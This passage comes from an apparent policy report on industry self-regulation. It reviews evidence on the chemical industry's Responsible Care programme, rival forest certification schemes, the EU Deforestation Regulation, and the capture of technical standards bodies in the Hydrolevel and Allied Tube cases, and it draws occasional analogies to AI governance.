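The headline reduction is 69%. But the table's estimates imply that, without the programme, there would have been more accidents in the second row than in the first, which is impossible because the second row is a subset of the first (212 of the 304 accidents). This can happen because the model estimates each row separately, and serious accidents are so rare that its estimates of how many would have happened without the programme are imprecise. The first two reductions are significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard, and the reduction in fatal accidents is not significant.

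Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme and found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the first estimate. Matching cannot allow for differences that the data don't record, so it would understate the benefit if riskier companies tended to join. At $26 million of property damage per accident, even the smaller reduction would prevent about $180 million of damage a year across the 1,037 member plants. The evidence that the programme made plants safer is encouraging, but weaker than the evidence that it did not make them cleaner.

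One reason for the difference may be who bears the harm. An explosion damages the company's own plant, injures its staff and raises its insurance premiums. Toxic fumes mostly harm the neighbours, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals on the federal list, so a company often gained nothing by releasing less of them.

Cutting pollution also tends to cost more than improving safety, because it usually requires new equipment or a redesigned process. A good deal of safety depends on managers being attentive, for example by guarding machinery, noticing a build-up of pressure and listening to workers who report faults, and workers have every reason to cooperate. Responsible Care was fairly good at getting management's attention, since chief executives had to sign the annual report, plants had to audit their own safety, and executives faced their peers at regional meetings every quarter.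 But it had no way to make companies spend money.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer this explanation for two results they already had, so it needs testing elsewhere. If it holds, a forum without penalties can help firms do what is already in their interest but will achieve little beyond that. An AI developer, for example, has its own reasons to stop thieves from copying a model that was expensive to train, but much weaker reasons to prevent harm that a customer does to strangers.

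### What certification changed

Government rules covered 13% of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, according to figures that Vidovic and colleagues cite. By then, companies could no longer distinguish themselves by following the codes, and outside supporters were losing interest. In 2002 the American Chemistry Council announced an overhaul that made certification by outside auditors compulsory from 2005. Every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

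Auditors from accredited firms visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants. Like the chemical distributors' auditors, they check that the company has a management system, meaning a routine for setting goals, measuring results and correcting mistakes. The company must also show progress, but the standard sets no limit on emissions, so an auditor can certify a plant that pollutes far more than its neighbour.

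Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, tested whether certification reduced emissions, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after certification with the change at other chemical plants over the same years. If members' emissions had fallen by 20% and everyone else's by 18%, they would have attributed only the extra two percentage points to certification. On average, they found no statistically discernible effect, and the result held under several sets of assumptions.

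A comparison that starts in 2005 might miss some of the benefit of certification. The council announced certification three years before it took effect, so conscientious companies may have cut pollution early, and those cuts would be counted as part of the old programme. But the audits don't appear to have made up for the lack of a pollution target.

Certification does not seem to have made plants much safer either. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no significant change in the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period. Accidents are so rare that the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Members may also have already made the cheap safety improvements in the 1990s.

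Audits of management systems may work better in other settings. Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues single out two careful studies, by Potoski and Prakash and by Toffel, which found that plants certified under ISO 14001 cut pollution more than uncertified ones. A third study found little benefit. The two programs' results may differ partly because plants choose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, while the American Chemistry Council required Responsible Care certification of every member, including reluctant ones.

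### What members gained

Companies kept paying for Responsible Care, so they presumably benefited from it. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, looked for that benefit in share prices. They studied 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, each of which killed or injured someone, and excluded Bhopal as too extreme. For 735 firms with chemical operations, they measured how far each share price differed from its expected path in the five days after another firm's accident.

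| Period | Average loss to other firms in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–84) | About 0.3% |
| After Bhopal, before Responsible Care (1985–89) | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began (1990–2000) | Negligible |

At the middle figure, a company worth $1 billion would lose $11 million because of another company's accident. Bhopal had led investors to treat each accident as news about the whole industry, but they seem to have stopped doing so after Responsible Care began.

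After Responsible Care began, an accident at a member's plant did less damage to every other chemical firm, whether or not that firm had joined. Members were no better protected than non-members when an accident happened elsewhere. They were paying for a benefit that outsiders got free, and Barnett and King do not claim to know why they kept doing so.

Barnett and King think the programme worked through communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions on advertising, and a central team helped companies respond to emergencies. People who already knew a plant and its managers may have read less into an accident there. Barnett and King did not measure any of this outreach, so their explanation is a guess that fits the data. It is also hard to separate the programme's effect from fading memories of Bhopal, though they tested whether reactions simply weakened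 as the years passed and found no significant sign of it.

Share prices fall after a competitor's accident partly because investors expect stricter rules or lost customers. If Responsible Care removed that expectation while members' pollution fell no faster than anyone else's, it reduced the threat of regulation without justifying the reduction, at least on pollution. The accident results allow a more favourable reading, that investors were right to worry less because members were running safer plants. Either way, the programme probably weakened one of the pressures that had created it, since competitors had less reason to press a member to improve once its accidents cost them almost nothing.

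## Did rival forest certification schemes raise standards?

No campaign group offered a stricter chemical label that customers could ask for instead of Responsible Care, so the trade association revised its codes when it chose to. In forestry, environmental groups helped to set up a certification scheme before the timber industry had one, and the industry responded with schemes of its own. Such rivalry can raise standards if buyers prefer the stricter label, or lower them if timber companies choose the easiest one.

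### Who founded the schemes

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments failed to agree on a binding treaty to protect forests. *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007) describes how leading environmental groups then turned to eco-labels, hoping these would do more for forests than diplomacy had.

Environmental groups, businesses and social activists founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993. It writes general principles, regional groups turn these into detailed standards, and separate companies audit forests and issue certificates. Another certificate, called "chain-of-custody", covers the sawmills, factories and traders that handle the wood afterwards.

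FSC's members vote in three chambers, which represent economic, social and environmental interests. Timber companies and retailers sit in the economic chamber, and trade unions in the social one. Each chamber holds a third of the votes, however many members it has, and those votes are split equally between members from richer and poorer countries. A policy motion now needs a majority in every chamber, so companies can block a rule but can't pass one that campaigners oppose. Companies had less power until 1996, when FSC raised the economic members' share of the votes from a quarter to a third.

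The American Forest & Paper Association, a trade body, launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in 1994 for reasons much like the chemical industry's. Nash reports that in polls commissioned by the large companies, about 55% of people believed the industry did not practise sustainable forestry. Regulation was also starting to restrict logging. In 1990 the US Fish and Wildlife Service listed the northern spotted owl as threatened, which ended logging on about 9 million acres of the Pacific Northwest.

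Members of the association had to adopt SFI, but at first nobody outside the industry checked whether they followed it. A letter to a green-building magazine, BuildingGreen's *AF&PA Not Doing Enough*, complained that members would face no external review. Members could later choose outside verification, and a minority did. In 2002 an independent board took control of SFI, which also gained a product label and certification by outside auditors. SFI separated fully from the trade association in 2007.

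European forest owners, many of them families with small holdings, created a third scheme in 1999, Pan European Forest Certification (PEFC), since renamed the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification. PEFC endorses national schemes that meet its benchmarks, rather than sending auditors to forests under a single standard of its own. It endorsed SFI in 2005 and now covers a larger area of forest than FSC.

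### What competition did to the rules

Christine Overdevest's *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes* (2010), the best-known optimistic account, argues that competition ratcheted up standards. Campaigners and buyers compared the schemes in public, and the industry-backed schemes had to close some of the gaps to remain acceptable. SFI fits this account, since it went from companies' own assurances to outside audits in eight years.

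Large retailers had considerable influence over this process. In 1999 Home Depot, the American home-improvement chain, promised to give preference to certified wood, which made it important to know which certificates were credible. Home Depot, FSC's American branch and SFI then helped fund the Meridian Institute's *Comparative Analysis of the Forest Stewardship Council and Sustainable Forestry Initiative*, which concluded that SFI, the industry scheme, might not address the full range of environmental and social concerns.

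Other researchers saw the same schemes diverging, or racing to the bottom. In *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020) think many of these disagreements arose because scholars meant different things by a strict standard. They separate three measures. Scope is the number of issues a standard covers. Prescriptiveness is how far it sets mandatory requirements on those issues. Performance levels, which they also call policy settings, are how demanding the requirements are. A standard that tells companies to have a policy on logging near streams includes that issue in its scope. One that forbids logging within 10 metres of a stream is also prescriptive, and a 30-metre limit would set a higher performance level.

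Judge-Lord and colleagues compared FSC's American standard with SFI's on 48 social and environmental issues from 2008 to 2016. The two schemes were very similar in scope, which stayed roughly constant. Both became more prescriptive, but FSC did so faster, so the gap between them widened, a pattern the researchers call "upwardly divergent". The wording of some rules shows how two standards can cover the same subject but have very different requirements.

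| Issue | FSC's American standard | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Converting forest to other uses | Prohibits it, except in limited areas with clear and lasting conservation benefits | No specific policy |
| Old-growth forest | Companies normally map it as conservation forest, and may do only restoration work there on public land | Companies support conservation programmes, with no duty to identify or restore old growth |
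| Threatened species | Companies survey for vulnerable species or assume that they are present | Companies have a programme to protect them at known sites |
| Indigenous peoples | Companies need free, prior and informed consent on public and private land | Companies have a written policy that commits them to respect rights |

The rules FSC added over the period were also more likely to cost companies money. Many of SFI's additions may have benefited the firms that had to follow them, which fits the evidence from Responsible Care that an industry programme gets members to do what already suits them.

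Standards rose in both schemes, and the industry scheme did not catch up. This is weaker evidence that competition raised standards than it seems, because nobody knows what SFI would have required without FSC. For instance, both schemes began to cover carbon emissions in 2010, and Judge-Lord and colleagues can't tell whether one copied the other or both reacted to something else. They also compared only the written rules, not how rigorously auditors applied them.

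The requirements for FSC certification also vary by region. *Differences that 'matter'?*, a comparison of rules on logging beside streams, found clear differences among FSC's regional standards, as well as between FSC and its industry-backed rivals in Canada and the United States.

The rivalry also worked against FSC's supporters, because a company that disliked FSC's ban on converting forest could choose SFI and still label its products. By the time of the comparison, the two schemes together covered about a third of America's commercially harvested timberland, including most of the land that corporations owned. Without SFI, some of the companies that chose it might have accepted FSC's rules, and others would probably have stayed uncertified. The overall effect on American forests depends on how many companies were in each group, which the comparison of written rules can't show.

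### Which firms joined

Strict rules achieve little if the worst firms join for the label and then ignore them. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises Lenox and Nash's study of four trade association programmes, which covered more than 4,000 American firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. In at least one programme the more polluting firms tended to join, and in another the cleaner firms did. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that did not comply.

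An invented example shows why expulsion might matter. Suppose membership is worth $2 million a year to any firm, because it impresses customers and helps show a court that the firm was not negligent. Following the rules costs a clean firm $1 million and a dirty firm $5 million. If the association never expels anyone, both firms can join, ignore the rules and keep the whole $2 million. If it reliably expels rule-breakers, the clean firm still gains $1 million by joining and complying, but the dirty firm would lose $3 million by doing so and therefore stays out.

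The programme that attracted cleaner firms, which Lenox does not name, was probably SFI, because Nash's chart of the associations' sanctions shows only SFI and the chemical distributors' programme going as far as expulsion. Responsible Care, which had never expelled anyone over its codes, attracted the dirtier firms.

This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from very few programmes, which differed in many ways besides their willingness to expel members. Lenox presents the explanation as speculation. The study also measured pollution, and a company with clean paper mills may still log its forests badly, so the results do not show whether SFI attracted the better foresters.

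Expulsion is one of the few punishments that antitrust law allows a trade association, and a firm that finds the rules too strict can leave. The threat of expulsion is therefore only as strong as the benefits of membership. Lenox suggests that government could increase those benefits, for example by favouring members in public contracts.

### What happened in the forests

Forest certification is hard to study for the same reason as Responsible Care. Companies choose whether to join, and a certificate is cheapest for those that already manage their forests well. The more careful studies match certified forests with uncertified ones that had similar terrain, access and past clearing, and compare how much each group changed after certification.

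In *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (2018), Allen Blackman, Leonard Goff and Marisol Rivera Planter used records for individual forest management units in Mexico and could not detect any effect of FSC certification on deforestation, either overall or for particular types of unit. This does not prove that the effect was zero, but certification may add little in Mexico because commercial logging already requires a government permit.

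In Chile the results were better. In *Impacts of Nonstate, Market-driven Governance on Chilean Forests* (2016), Robert Heilmayr and Eric Lambin studied three private arrangements meant to stop companies replacing natural forest with timber plantations: FSC, a Chilean industry-backed scheme called CERTFOR, and an agreement between timber companies and campaign groups that followed a boycott threat. The arrangements reduced deforestation on participating properties by 2% to 23%, and the more collaborative ones did better than the more confrontational ones. FSC's rules directly addressed the clearing that Heilmayr and Lambin measured. At the time, it refused to certify most plantations that had replaced natural forest since 1994, so a company that kept clearing risked losing access to the label.

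Daniela Miteva, Colby Loucks and Subhrendu Pattanayak (2015) found that between 2000 and 2008, FSC certification in Indonesia reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points, and villagers relied less on firewood and had fewer respiratory infections. But certification also increased the area of small gaps inside the forest by 4 square kilometres on average.

Laura Villalobos, Jessica Coria and Anna Nordén (2018) studied small private forest owners in Sweden, some certified under FSC and some under PEFC. Certification had not improved any of the environmental outcomes they measured, and they recommended tighter standards and stronger monitoring.

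Joeri Zwerts and colleagues set up camera traps in 14 logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, half of them FSC-certified, for *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (2024). The cameras took 1.3 million photographs of 55 mammal species. Mammals heavier than 100 kilograms, such as forest elephants, appeared 2.7 times as often in the certified concessions, and those between 10 and 100 kilograms 2.5 times as often. Uncertified concessions had proportionally more rodents and other small animals.

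Logging in this region harms large animals mainly because hunters use the new roads. Certified companies close old roads, check vehicles for bushmeat and give their workers other sources of meat, so certification could plausibly explain the gap in animal numbers. However, the study compared the concessions during only one period and had no record of how many animals lived there before certification. Companies whose forests already had more elephants and fewer hunters may have found it easier to get a certificate. The gap is large enough that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

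Certification seems to have worked best where a specific rule addressed a specific harm that local law did not already prevent, as with plantations in Chile and hunting roads in Central Africa. This pattern comes from five studies that measured different outcomes using different methods, so it could easily be wrong. Certification's effect is also limited because most certified forest is in Europe and North America, while FSC's founders were worried largely about the loss of tropical forest.

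### When a certificate became compulsory

FSC certification is voluntary, but a government can make it a condition of a licence. Guatemala did this in the Maya Biosphere Reserve, a protected area it created in the north of the country in 1990. In part of the reserve, the protected-areas agency gave 12 community groups and two timber companies 25-year concessions to harvest wood. Each holder had to obtain an FSC certificate within three years and keep it. This made the FSC rules binding, since a holder that stopped following them would breach its contract and could lose its concession. The agency later cancelled at least two community concessions that had run into serious trouble.

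A 2008 study by David Hughell and Rebecca Butterfield for the Rainforest Alliance, a conservation group that also certified forests, found that between 2002 and 2007 the clearing rate across the whole reserve was about 20 times that in the certified concessions. The comparison almost certainly overstates the effect of certification. Some concessions were remote, and their holders had long-term rights to sell the timber, which gave them good reason to keep cattle ranchers out even without certification. The Rainforest Alliance also had an interest in a favourable result. The case is still notable because the state provided the penalty and relied on a private scheme for the inspection.

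Governments can also influence certification schemes through the timber they buy. Britain decided that its central departments should buy only legal and sustainable timber, and in 2004 its advisers assessed five schemes against its criteria. FSC and the Canadian national standard passed. PEFC, SFI and a Malaysian scheme were accepted as evidence that timber was legal, but not that it was sustainable. PEFC and SFI changed their rules, and the British government accepted both the following year. This is probably better evidence for ratcheting than the general trend in standards, because the schemes knew what they had failed on, stood to lose customers and changed quickly.

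Meidinger (2006), in *The Administrative Law of Global Private-Public Regulation*, observed that forest certification was nominally voluntary but increasingly mandatory in practice, and that it was gradually becoming linked to government programmes. But when a government buys only certified timber, companies can still sell elsewhere, and a scheme that fails the government's assessment loses only one customer. European lawmakers had to decide whether to go further and treat a certificate as proof that a company had obeyed the law.

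### Why EU law does not accept a certificate as proof

Since 2013 the EU Timber Regulation has required companies that bring timber to the European market to check that it was legally harvested. FSC told its certificate holders that the regulation did not exempt timber certified by voluntary schemes from these checks, although companies could use certification as part of them.

The EU Deforestation Regulation, which replaces the timber law, covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber and soya as well as wood. Companies may sell these products in the EU only if they were produced legally in their country of origin, on land that has not been converted from forest to farmland since 31 December 2020. Wood must also have been harvested without degrading the forest. The company that first puts a product on the EU market, usually the importer, generally has to record where it was produced, assess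 the risk of a breach and reduce any risk that is more than negligible. Small producers in low-risk countries have lighter duties.

The importer may use a certificate as evidence in its risk assessment but remains liable if the product breaks the rules. The European Commission's *Draft Commission Notice on the Guidance Document for Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026) gives several reasons for caution, including that the schemes were not designed around the regulation's requirements. For example, they may use a different cut-off date or not check whether the producer obeyed local law. Chain-of-custody certificates generally trace wood to the previous company that handled it, whereas the regulation requires the location of the plot where the tree grew.

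Under a system called mass balance, a mill can mix 60 tonnes of certified wood with 40 tonnes of unknown origin and sell 60 tonnes as certified. The amount sold as certified matches the amount bought, but any particular plank may come from the unknown 40 tonnes, so the Commission does not allow products mixed in this way.

The Commission also doubts that some schemes are reliable. It cites earlier studies that found uneven transparency, chain-of-custody systems vulnerable to fraud, and some private schemes without independent audits. It tells importers to look for conflicts of interest and not to treat assurances from a scheme or its auditors as conclusive. ECOS (2026), an environmental group that works on standards, reviewed FSC, PEFC and other schemes and likewise found that they offer limited support for compliance with the regulation.

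Keeping importers liable even when their products are certified gives them a reason to prefer schemes that catch problems. A reasonable objection is that certified companies end up paying for two sets of checks, which gives them less reason to stay certified. But if a certificate were enough to satisfy the law, every importer would want one, many would want the cheapest, and schemes would have a strong incentive to compete by being lenient.

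The Commission has not dismissed certification altogether and plans a public repository with information on what each scheme covers. In slides from an August 2026 meeting with the schemes, the European Forest Institute advised companies to record which of the regulation's requirements a scheme helps with, where it falls short and what else they have done to fill the gap (EFI, 2026).

European law does accept one kind of document, a valid government export licence, as proof that timber is legal, though not that it is deforestation-free. Some timber-exporting countries have signed agreements with the EU under which their governments license each shipment, and Indonesia began issuing these licences in 2016. The presumption of compliance for European toy makers goes further because the EU commissions the toy standards and decides which to recognise. It has no comparable control over FSC or PEFC.

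The Deforestation Regulation entered into force in June 2023, but legislators have twice postponed the date companies must comply, from December 2024 to December 2025 and then by another year. Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) reported at the end of October that the rules were due to take effect on 30 December 2026. Small firms have until 30 June 2027 for most products, but not for timber the old regulation already covered. Wood harvested before 29 June 2023 can remain under the old rules until the end of 2029.

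The list of products was still changing in the last months before the deadline. The Commission adopted changes to it in July 2026, after proposing to remove leather and retreaded tyres, among other things. In November, Defra's *The UK’s approach to deforestation regulations* (2026) still described the list as subject to proposed changes. Britain expects to introduce its own rules in 2027 for businesses with a turnover above £1 million. These would at first require only that producers obeyed local law, with a deforestation-free standard to follow later.

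## Whom do technical standards committees favour?

Technical standards committees tend to favour firms that can afford to send people to meetings for years, though newcomers also gain a good deal from a common standard. A timber company that disliked FSC's rules could choose SFI instead, but a company that makes boilers or electrical fittings often has no alternative, because inspectors, insurers and lawmakers all use the same code, which its competitors may have helped to write.

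### From proposal to law

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation, accredits engineering societies, trade associations and other bodies that write standards, and approves their work as American National Standards. The process usually starts when somebody proposes a new rule or a change to an old one. A working group of volunteers drafts the text and passes it to a larger committee, the "consensus body", which votes on it. Consensus requires more than a simple majority but not unanimity, and the committee must consider every objection and try to resolve it.

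The body also publishes the draft so that anyone the standard would directly affect can comment, and under ANSI rules it must answer objections in writing. Opponents can appeal to ANSI, which considers only whether the body followed its procedures, not the quality of the standard.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), work similarly, except that countries vote instead of firms. Each country has one member organisation, which casts one vote on the final draft. A German manufacturer therefore works through its national standards body, DIN, and an American one through ANSI.

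A published standard is voluntary until a legislature writes it into law, an agency adopts it in a regulation, or a buyer puts it in a contract. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) describes how American policy came to encourage this. Since 1996, a federal law has generally required agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies.

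### Who pays for a seat

Membership fees are often a small part of the cost of sitting on a committee. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical rules for exchanging data over the internet, has no membership fee. Most committee members are volunteers whose employers pay their salaries and travel, so the main expense is their time.

Suppose a company pays an engineer $200,000 a year, and she spends a fifth of her time on a standards committee, with $10,000 a year in travel costs. Her seat costs the company $50,000 a year, which a manufacturer with $20 million of sales at stake would probably pay. A better standard might save a million households $2 a year each, or $2 million in total, but no household would spend $50,000 to save $2. The committee will therefore hear much more from manufacturers than from their customers, even if nobody intends to exclude the customers.

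Distance and poverty have a similar effect. China and India are often under-represented on international committees, according to the University of Oxford's *Demystifying Private Sector Standards Bodies*. The IETF's parent organisation pays for some people from developing countries to take part.

### Who gets their way internationally

ISO and the IEC produce about 85% of international product standards. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Büthe and Mattli examined who influences ISO, the IEC and the body that writes international accounting rules. They reported in The Regulatory Review that they had surveyed more than 2,000 firms in several countries and conducted over 200 interviews.

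Büthe and Mattli found that influence depended on whether a country's standards organisations could give firms timely information and speak for them with a single voice, rather than on the size of its economy. European countries typically have one national body that does this. A German firm can hear about a proposal while the working group is still drafting it, and arrive with a position that other German firms support. American firms belong to many separate standards bodies, so they may hear later and disagree with one another in public.

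American firms and standards bodies had a different explanation, complaining that European countries increasingly voted as a bloc, according to AICGS (2011), a Washington institute that studies Germany. The suspicion is reasonable, since the EU's members can cast up to 27 votes against America's one. The survey supports the first explanation better, but it relies on managers' own accounts of how much influence they had. If Büthe and Mattli are right, a regulator or campaign group would also do better to join the drafting early than to wait for the vote.

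### How commercial interest slows agreement

Academics and government researchers dominated the IETF's early years. As the internet became a business, the share of participants from the private sector rose from roughly 50% in 1993 to over 80% by 2001. Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2010, published in the American Economic Review in 2012) measured how this shift affected the speed of the IETF's work.

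At the IETF, anyone can post a draft, which a working group discusses by email and at three meetings a year. The group's chair then judges whether there is "rough consensus", a steering group reviews the draft, and the whole organisation gets a last chance to comment. Companies have reason to fight over standards because they carry the IETF's endorsement. Informational and experimental documents go through the same procedure without that endorsement, so they show how long a draft takes when little money is at stake.

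Simcoe collected 2,601 drafts that working groups had received between 1993 and 2003. For each group, he measured the share of organisations on its email list that had commercial addresses, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. He then tested whether a higher share delayed standards more than other documents. He compared the two because a committee slowed by a difficult subject or a lazy chair should have been slow with both.

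Standards took 774 days on average, and the other documents took 595. Each additional percentage point of commercial membership added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. Commercial membership rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of about 234 days. Simcoe's other methods gave somewhat different estimates.

| Method | Extra days per percentage point | Implied delay for 30 points |
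|---|---|---|
| All published documents | 7.8 | 234 days |
| Only standards and other documents with similar characteristics | 6.8 | 204 days |
| Documents from the same working group | 5.4 | 162 days |
| Allowing for authors who withdraw a disputed draft as a standard and publish it as information | 12.3 | 369 days |

The last figure is the least precise, but all four point the same way. They don't show that the delay was harmful. In Simcoe's model, waiting can produce a better technology, and committees wait too long only when firms profit from having their own design chosen and cannot cheaply compensate the firms whose designs lose. Simcoe did not measure whether the slower standards were better for users.

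The delays were longest for applications such as instant messaging, where companies were launching new products fastest. A regulator that waits for industry consensus may therefore wait longest when the technology is changing fastest. This is a concern for the EU's AI Act, which relies on harmonised standards.

### The boiler letter

Commercial members can also use a committee to hurt a competitor, as the U.S. Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) shows. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a boiler code that 46 states had adopted. The code requires every heating boiler to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. A new competitor, Hydrolevel, sold one that waited briefly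 before cutting off the fuel, so that bubbling water would not trigger it by mistake. In early 1971 an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, switched to Hydrolevel.

John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. ASME's staff followed routine and passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. By calling it "unofficial", he avoided showing it to the rest of the subcommittee.

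The reply, sent on ASME's stationery, warned that a time delay would leave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. This was misleading, because an installer could place the device high enough to allow for the delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

Hydrolevel demanded a correction in 1972. By then James chaired the subcommittee, which confirmed part of the original reply. ASME's main committee wrote that the code allowed time delays, but customers stayed wary. After a newspaper article in 1974, ASME investigated and cleared all its officials without discovering that James had helped to write the question. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

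Six of the nine judges found ASME liable under antitrust law. The majority reasoned that customers had believed the letter because it carried ASME's name, so ASME should answer for officials who appeared to speak for it, even if they were serving their own employers. A standards body liable only for conduct it had approved would be safer not knowing what its committees did. The judges did not decide whether a body would also be liable for an honest interpretation with reasonable safety grounds.

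The three dissenters pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed a nonprofit organisation to damages that could ruin it. The trial court had awarded more than $7 million against ASME, though an appeals court ordered a new calculation. Such frauds may well be rare, but ASME's own investigation missed this one, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to how common they are. In 1973 a McDonnell & Miller executive had praised James's skill in getting code-making bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products", and linked that skill to the company's market share of more than 70%.

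### The packed meeting

The steel companies in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), a U.S. Supreme Court case, used a cruder method. The National Fire Protection Association, whose members include firefighters, insurers, manufacturers and officials, writes the National Electrical Code. In 1980 nearly all conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls, was steel. Indian Head made plastic conduit and asked the association to add it to the code. An expert panel approved the proposal, which then needed only a simple majority at the annual meeting.

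Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and other steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied recruited 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. The steel group spent over $100,000 on fees and attendance, and its leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell people when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 to 390, but would have passed by 390 to 164 without the recruits.

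A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples, but the trial judge set the verdict aside because firms may generally lobby together for legislation without breaking antitrust law. Allied argued that this protected it because many states copied the code into their statutes, but the Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. It held that a private association whose members have commercial reasons to exclude a competitor is not a legislature, even if legislatures usually adopt its code. Allied could not defend itself by showing that it had kept to the letter of the association's rules, because private standards can be expected to help competition only if there are safeguards against biased members. The ruling covered the damage that exclusion from the code did in the market by itself, apart from any state's adoption of it.

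Allied may have had a legitimate safety concern. Its lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that there was scientific evidence that plastic conduit was dangerous in a fire, and in 1984 the association allowed the product only in buildings of up to three storeys. But few of the recruits had the technical documents and none spoke at the meeting, so the vote can't be used to judge how strong that evidence was.

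### Balance rules and appeals

Standards bodies had worried about dominance long before these cases. An international association for testing materials, founded in 1898, aimed to divide its committees almost equally between producers and consumers. In 1980 the White House budget office listed procedures that a standards body had to follow before federal agencies could take part, but it dropped the list in 1982. In 1998 it defined a proper standards body by five attributes: openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. Baron and colleagues think the Allied Tube ruling may have influenced this change.

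In 2004 Congress gave standards bodies that follow those principles some protection from antitrust law. They can avoid triple damages, and courts must weigh the benefits of their conduct against the harm instead of condemning it automatically. Companies that sit on the committees do not get this protection.

Under ANSI's traditional test for balance, no interest category, such as producers or users, should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee writing a safety standard, or a majority on any other committee. If a category exceeds its limit, the organisation must try to recruit other members, but it does not have to reject the standard. Federal Trade Commission staff noted in 1983 that organisations seldom applied such quotas to the working groups that draft the text. The IETF has no quota and relies on being open to everyone, but company employees still came to make up more than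 80% of its participants.

Appeals can work, as ANSI (2026) showed in a dispute over training for forensic document examiners, who look for forged handwriting and documents. Andrew Sulner, an examiner, complained that people who had trained full-time dominated the committee and had removed a part-time route into the profession. The organisation that wrote the standard denied this. In August 2026 an ANSI panel reversed the standard's approval because the organisation could not show that it had investigated a written complaint of dominance from January 2024. The panel did not decide whether the complaint was justified, and had no power to restore the part-time route. It also noted that one group can dominate a committee even when its membership is numerically balanced.

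The panel was a review by peers, as all six members came from other standards organisations, including ASME. Internal reviews had failed both Hydrolevel and Indian Head, and each got a remedy only by suing. The public would find it harder to sue over a weak safety standard, since a rule that every manufacturer can easily meet usually excludes no competitor. Antitrust law therefore protects better against firms capturing a standard to shut out competitors than against firms capturing it to keep safety requirements weak.

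### When standards open a market

A common standard can help the newcomers that established firms would like to exclude. If testing a boiler device cost $50,000 and 46 states each had their own code, a new manufacturer would have to spend $2.3 million to sell in all of them, compared with $50,000 under a single code. Standards also make products compatible. Any company can build on the internet's published protocols, and Simcoe suggests that the internet succeeded as a platform partly because engineers had finished many of the important ones before commercial interests arrived. Several governments had backed a rival set of network standards, but conflicts between telephone companies and computer makers such as IBM undermined it.

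These benefits probably outweigh the harm when products must work together and companies have not yet committed themselves to a design. A company gains little from a network standard that nobody else adopts, so it has a reason to compromise. Safety standards give companies less reason to do so. A boiler does not have to be compatible with a competitor's boiler, so an established manufacturer loses nothing if the competitor's design fails the code. Frontier AI models are more like boilers in this respect. The evidence for this contrast is thin, mostly one study of an unusual organisation and two lawsuits about companies that were caught.

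The form of the rule probably matters too. Indian Head needed votes because the code listed approved types of conduit. If the code had set a limit on smoke and flame, the company could have tried to prove that plastic met it. Somebody would still have had to interpret the limit, and Hydrolevel was harmed by the way a code was interpreted.

Regulators also use these standards because they lack the expertise to write their own. The boiler code was about 18,000 pages long by 1982, and few states could have produced anything like it. But officials can adopt standards too readily. Critics faulted the federal workplace-safety agency for adopting large numbers of industry standards, some of them out of date. According to evidence that Allied's lawyer cited, 26 states adopted the electrical code word for word, and 19 made changes, typically to ten or eleven of its 114 articles. The states that made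 changes got the committee's expertise and could still overrule it.

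## When has an industry rulebook become law with outside inspection?

Rules that an industry helped to write have gained both legal force and outside inspectors in at least three fields: chemical weapons, drug testing and steam boilers. Firms acting alone did not start the process in any of these fields. American states gave the boiler and electrical codes legal force by adopting them, but adopting a code does not by itself provide inspectors.

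### The chemical weapons treaty

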